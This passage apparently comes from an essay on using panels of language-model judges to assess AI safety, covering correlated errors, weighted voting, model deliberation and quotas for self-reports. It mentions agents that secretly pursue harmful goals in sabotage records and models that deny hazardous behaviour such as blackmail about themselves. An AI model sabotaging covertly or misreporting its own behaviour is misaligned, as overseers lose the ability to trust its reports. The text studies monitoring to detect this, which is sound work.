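Using better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate ones were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Models can also be confident in the errors they share. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed on 6 of 46 difficult science questions, and the wrong answers GPT-4.1 shared with the Claude models were mostly ones they gave consistently. The sample is small, and the paper presents this result as exploratory.

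Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without an answer key, which is to put a claim and its opposite to each model separately. If two models each accept both statements, they share at least one error. In the worst case they measured, 37 percent of the claims that two models' written answers agreed on were false, and this check alone proved that at least 11 percent were. A developer could use it on a panel by asking each judge whether the target could delete a file and, separately, whether it never would. But the check finds nothing if the judges always submit rational judgment sets, as the aggregation theorems assume, because such judges never accept both statements. It therefore can't distinguish judges who all wrongly answer "never" from judges who are right.

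### Can a panel beat its best member?

A panel's majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how plausible everyday events are, reports a clear case in an appendix. It tested eleven judges, made from six models with and without extended reasoning. The hardest items were somewhat implausible events, such as a hockey player catching a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field. A majority vote of the six stronger judges got 48 percent of these right, while the best of the six got 57 percent. Among the five weaker judges, the majority got 33 percent and the best judge got 47 percent.

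Baghel and colleagues attribute this to shared errors, which had an average correlation of 0.49 among the stronger judges. All eleven judges got the same five of the 30 items wrong. But at least six of the judges were right on less than half of the 30 items, and a majority vote among such judges can be less accurate than the individual judges even when their errors are independent. The test is also small, so a difference of nine percentage points is only about three items.

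Another way to improve a panel is to give better judges more weight. If judges err independently, the best weight for each is the logarithm of its odds of being right. A judge who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41. Five of the weaker judges have a combined weight of 2.03, so the best rule for a panel of these six is a dictatorship, in which the panel always follows the 90 percent judge.

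The difficulty is to find out who the good judges are. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, estimate this from the pattern of agreement alone. Their program guesses the right answers from the models' votes, rates each model by how often it agrees with those guesses, uses the ratings to improve the guesses, and repeats this until the numbers settle. They tried it with nine small models on 1,560 questions about school subjects, common sense and arithmetic:

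| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 63.0 percent |
| Best single model | 75.0 percent |
| Average of each model's repeated answers, equal weights | 71.4 percent |
| The same, with weights from the pattern of agreement | 76.9 percent |
| The same, with weights from known answers | 76.2 percent |

Simple majority voting did twelve points worse than the best model because weak models outvoted it. Voting with the estimated weights did better than the best model, though most of the gain came from the arithmetic problems. The weighted method was also badly overconfident: its average confidence was 99 percent, but only 77 percent of its answers were right.

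Using this method on self-reports would be risky. If nine of ten models deny a real hazard, the program will rate the tenth as unreliable. Rozza and colleagues' proof that agreement reveals each model's reliability also requires at least three possible answers. If the only answers are "yes" and "no", and they are equally common, a panel whose members are each right 70 percent of the time produces the same pattern of agreement as one whose members are each wrong 70 percent of the time.

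### Letting the models talk

The judges can also discuss a question before they answer, which List and Pettit mentioned as a way for a group to align its members' views. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a simulated chat room. Each model first answered alone, and then the three exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree.

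One study tested groups of models on four tasks: estimating the number of disks in a jar, rating research papers, spotting sabotage in the records of AI agents, and forecasting football matches. On all four, the groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the average of their members' first answers. In the jar task, letting the models see each other's estimates without discussing them also helped, but less. Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion in either of the two tasks where they were tested.

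The sabotage task is the closest of these to a safety panel. The models read 50 records, and in 25 of them the agent secretly pursued a harmful goal. Discussion improved the ratings in 19 of those 25, and the models still did not suspect the harmless agents.

But in three of the four tasks, a single model beat the groups that discussed the question. Google's model did so for the jar and the football, and Anthropic's for the papers. A developer who knew in advance which model would do best should have asked only that one, but Google's model, which was best at two tasks, was the worst at spotting sabotage. A mixed panel is useful here because it does fairly well without anyone having to know which member to trust.

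Each discussion covered a single question, so the study doesn't test whether discussion removes contradictions between linked claims. It plausibly would if the models ended up giving the same answer on every claim, because any aggregation rule that satisfies unanimity would then return their shared judgment set.

### Setting a quota for self-reports

The arithmetic of shared errors applies to any subject, but the measured correlations may not hold for every subject. In the sabotage task, the models judged another agent's actions using a record of what it had done. A model predicting its own behaviour usually has no such record, and it is biased in its own favour in a way that doesn't show up in answers to science questions. Blandfort and Pawar came closest to studying a panel of self-reports when they averaged several models' answers about themselves, but they didn't test linked yes-or-no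 claims or different quotas.

A developer can measure the missing numbers on cases with known answers. They run the target in situations that are easy to stage, record what it does, and ask the judges about the same situations without showing them the results. The developer can then calculate how often the judges admit real hazards, raise false alarms, and make the same errors, which is enough to choose a quota. Estimating these rates well takes a fair number of cases. If a judge admits 15 of 50 known hazards, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 44 percent.

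The quota may also not work for situations the developer can't stage. Models deny serious behaviour more firmly, so a quota that works for questions about sycophancy could be far too high for questions about blackmail.
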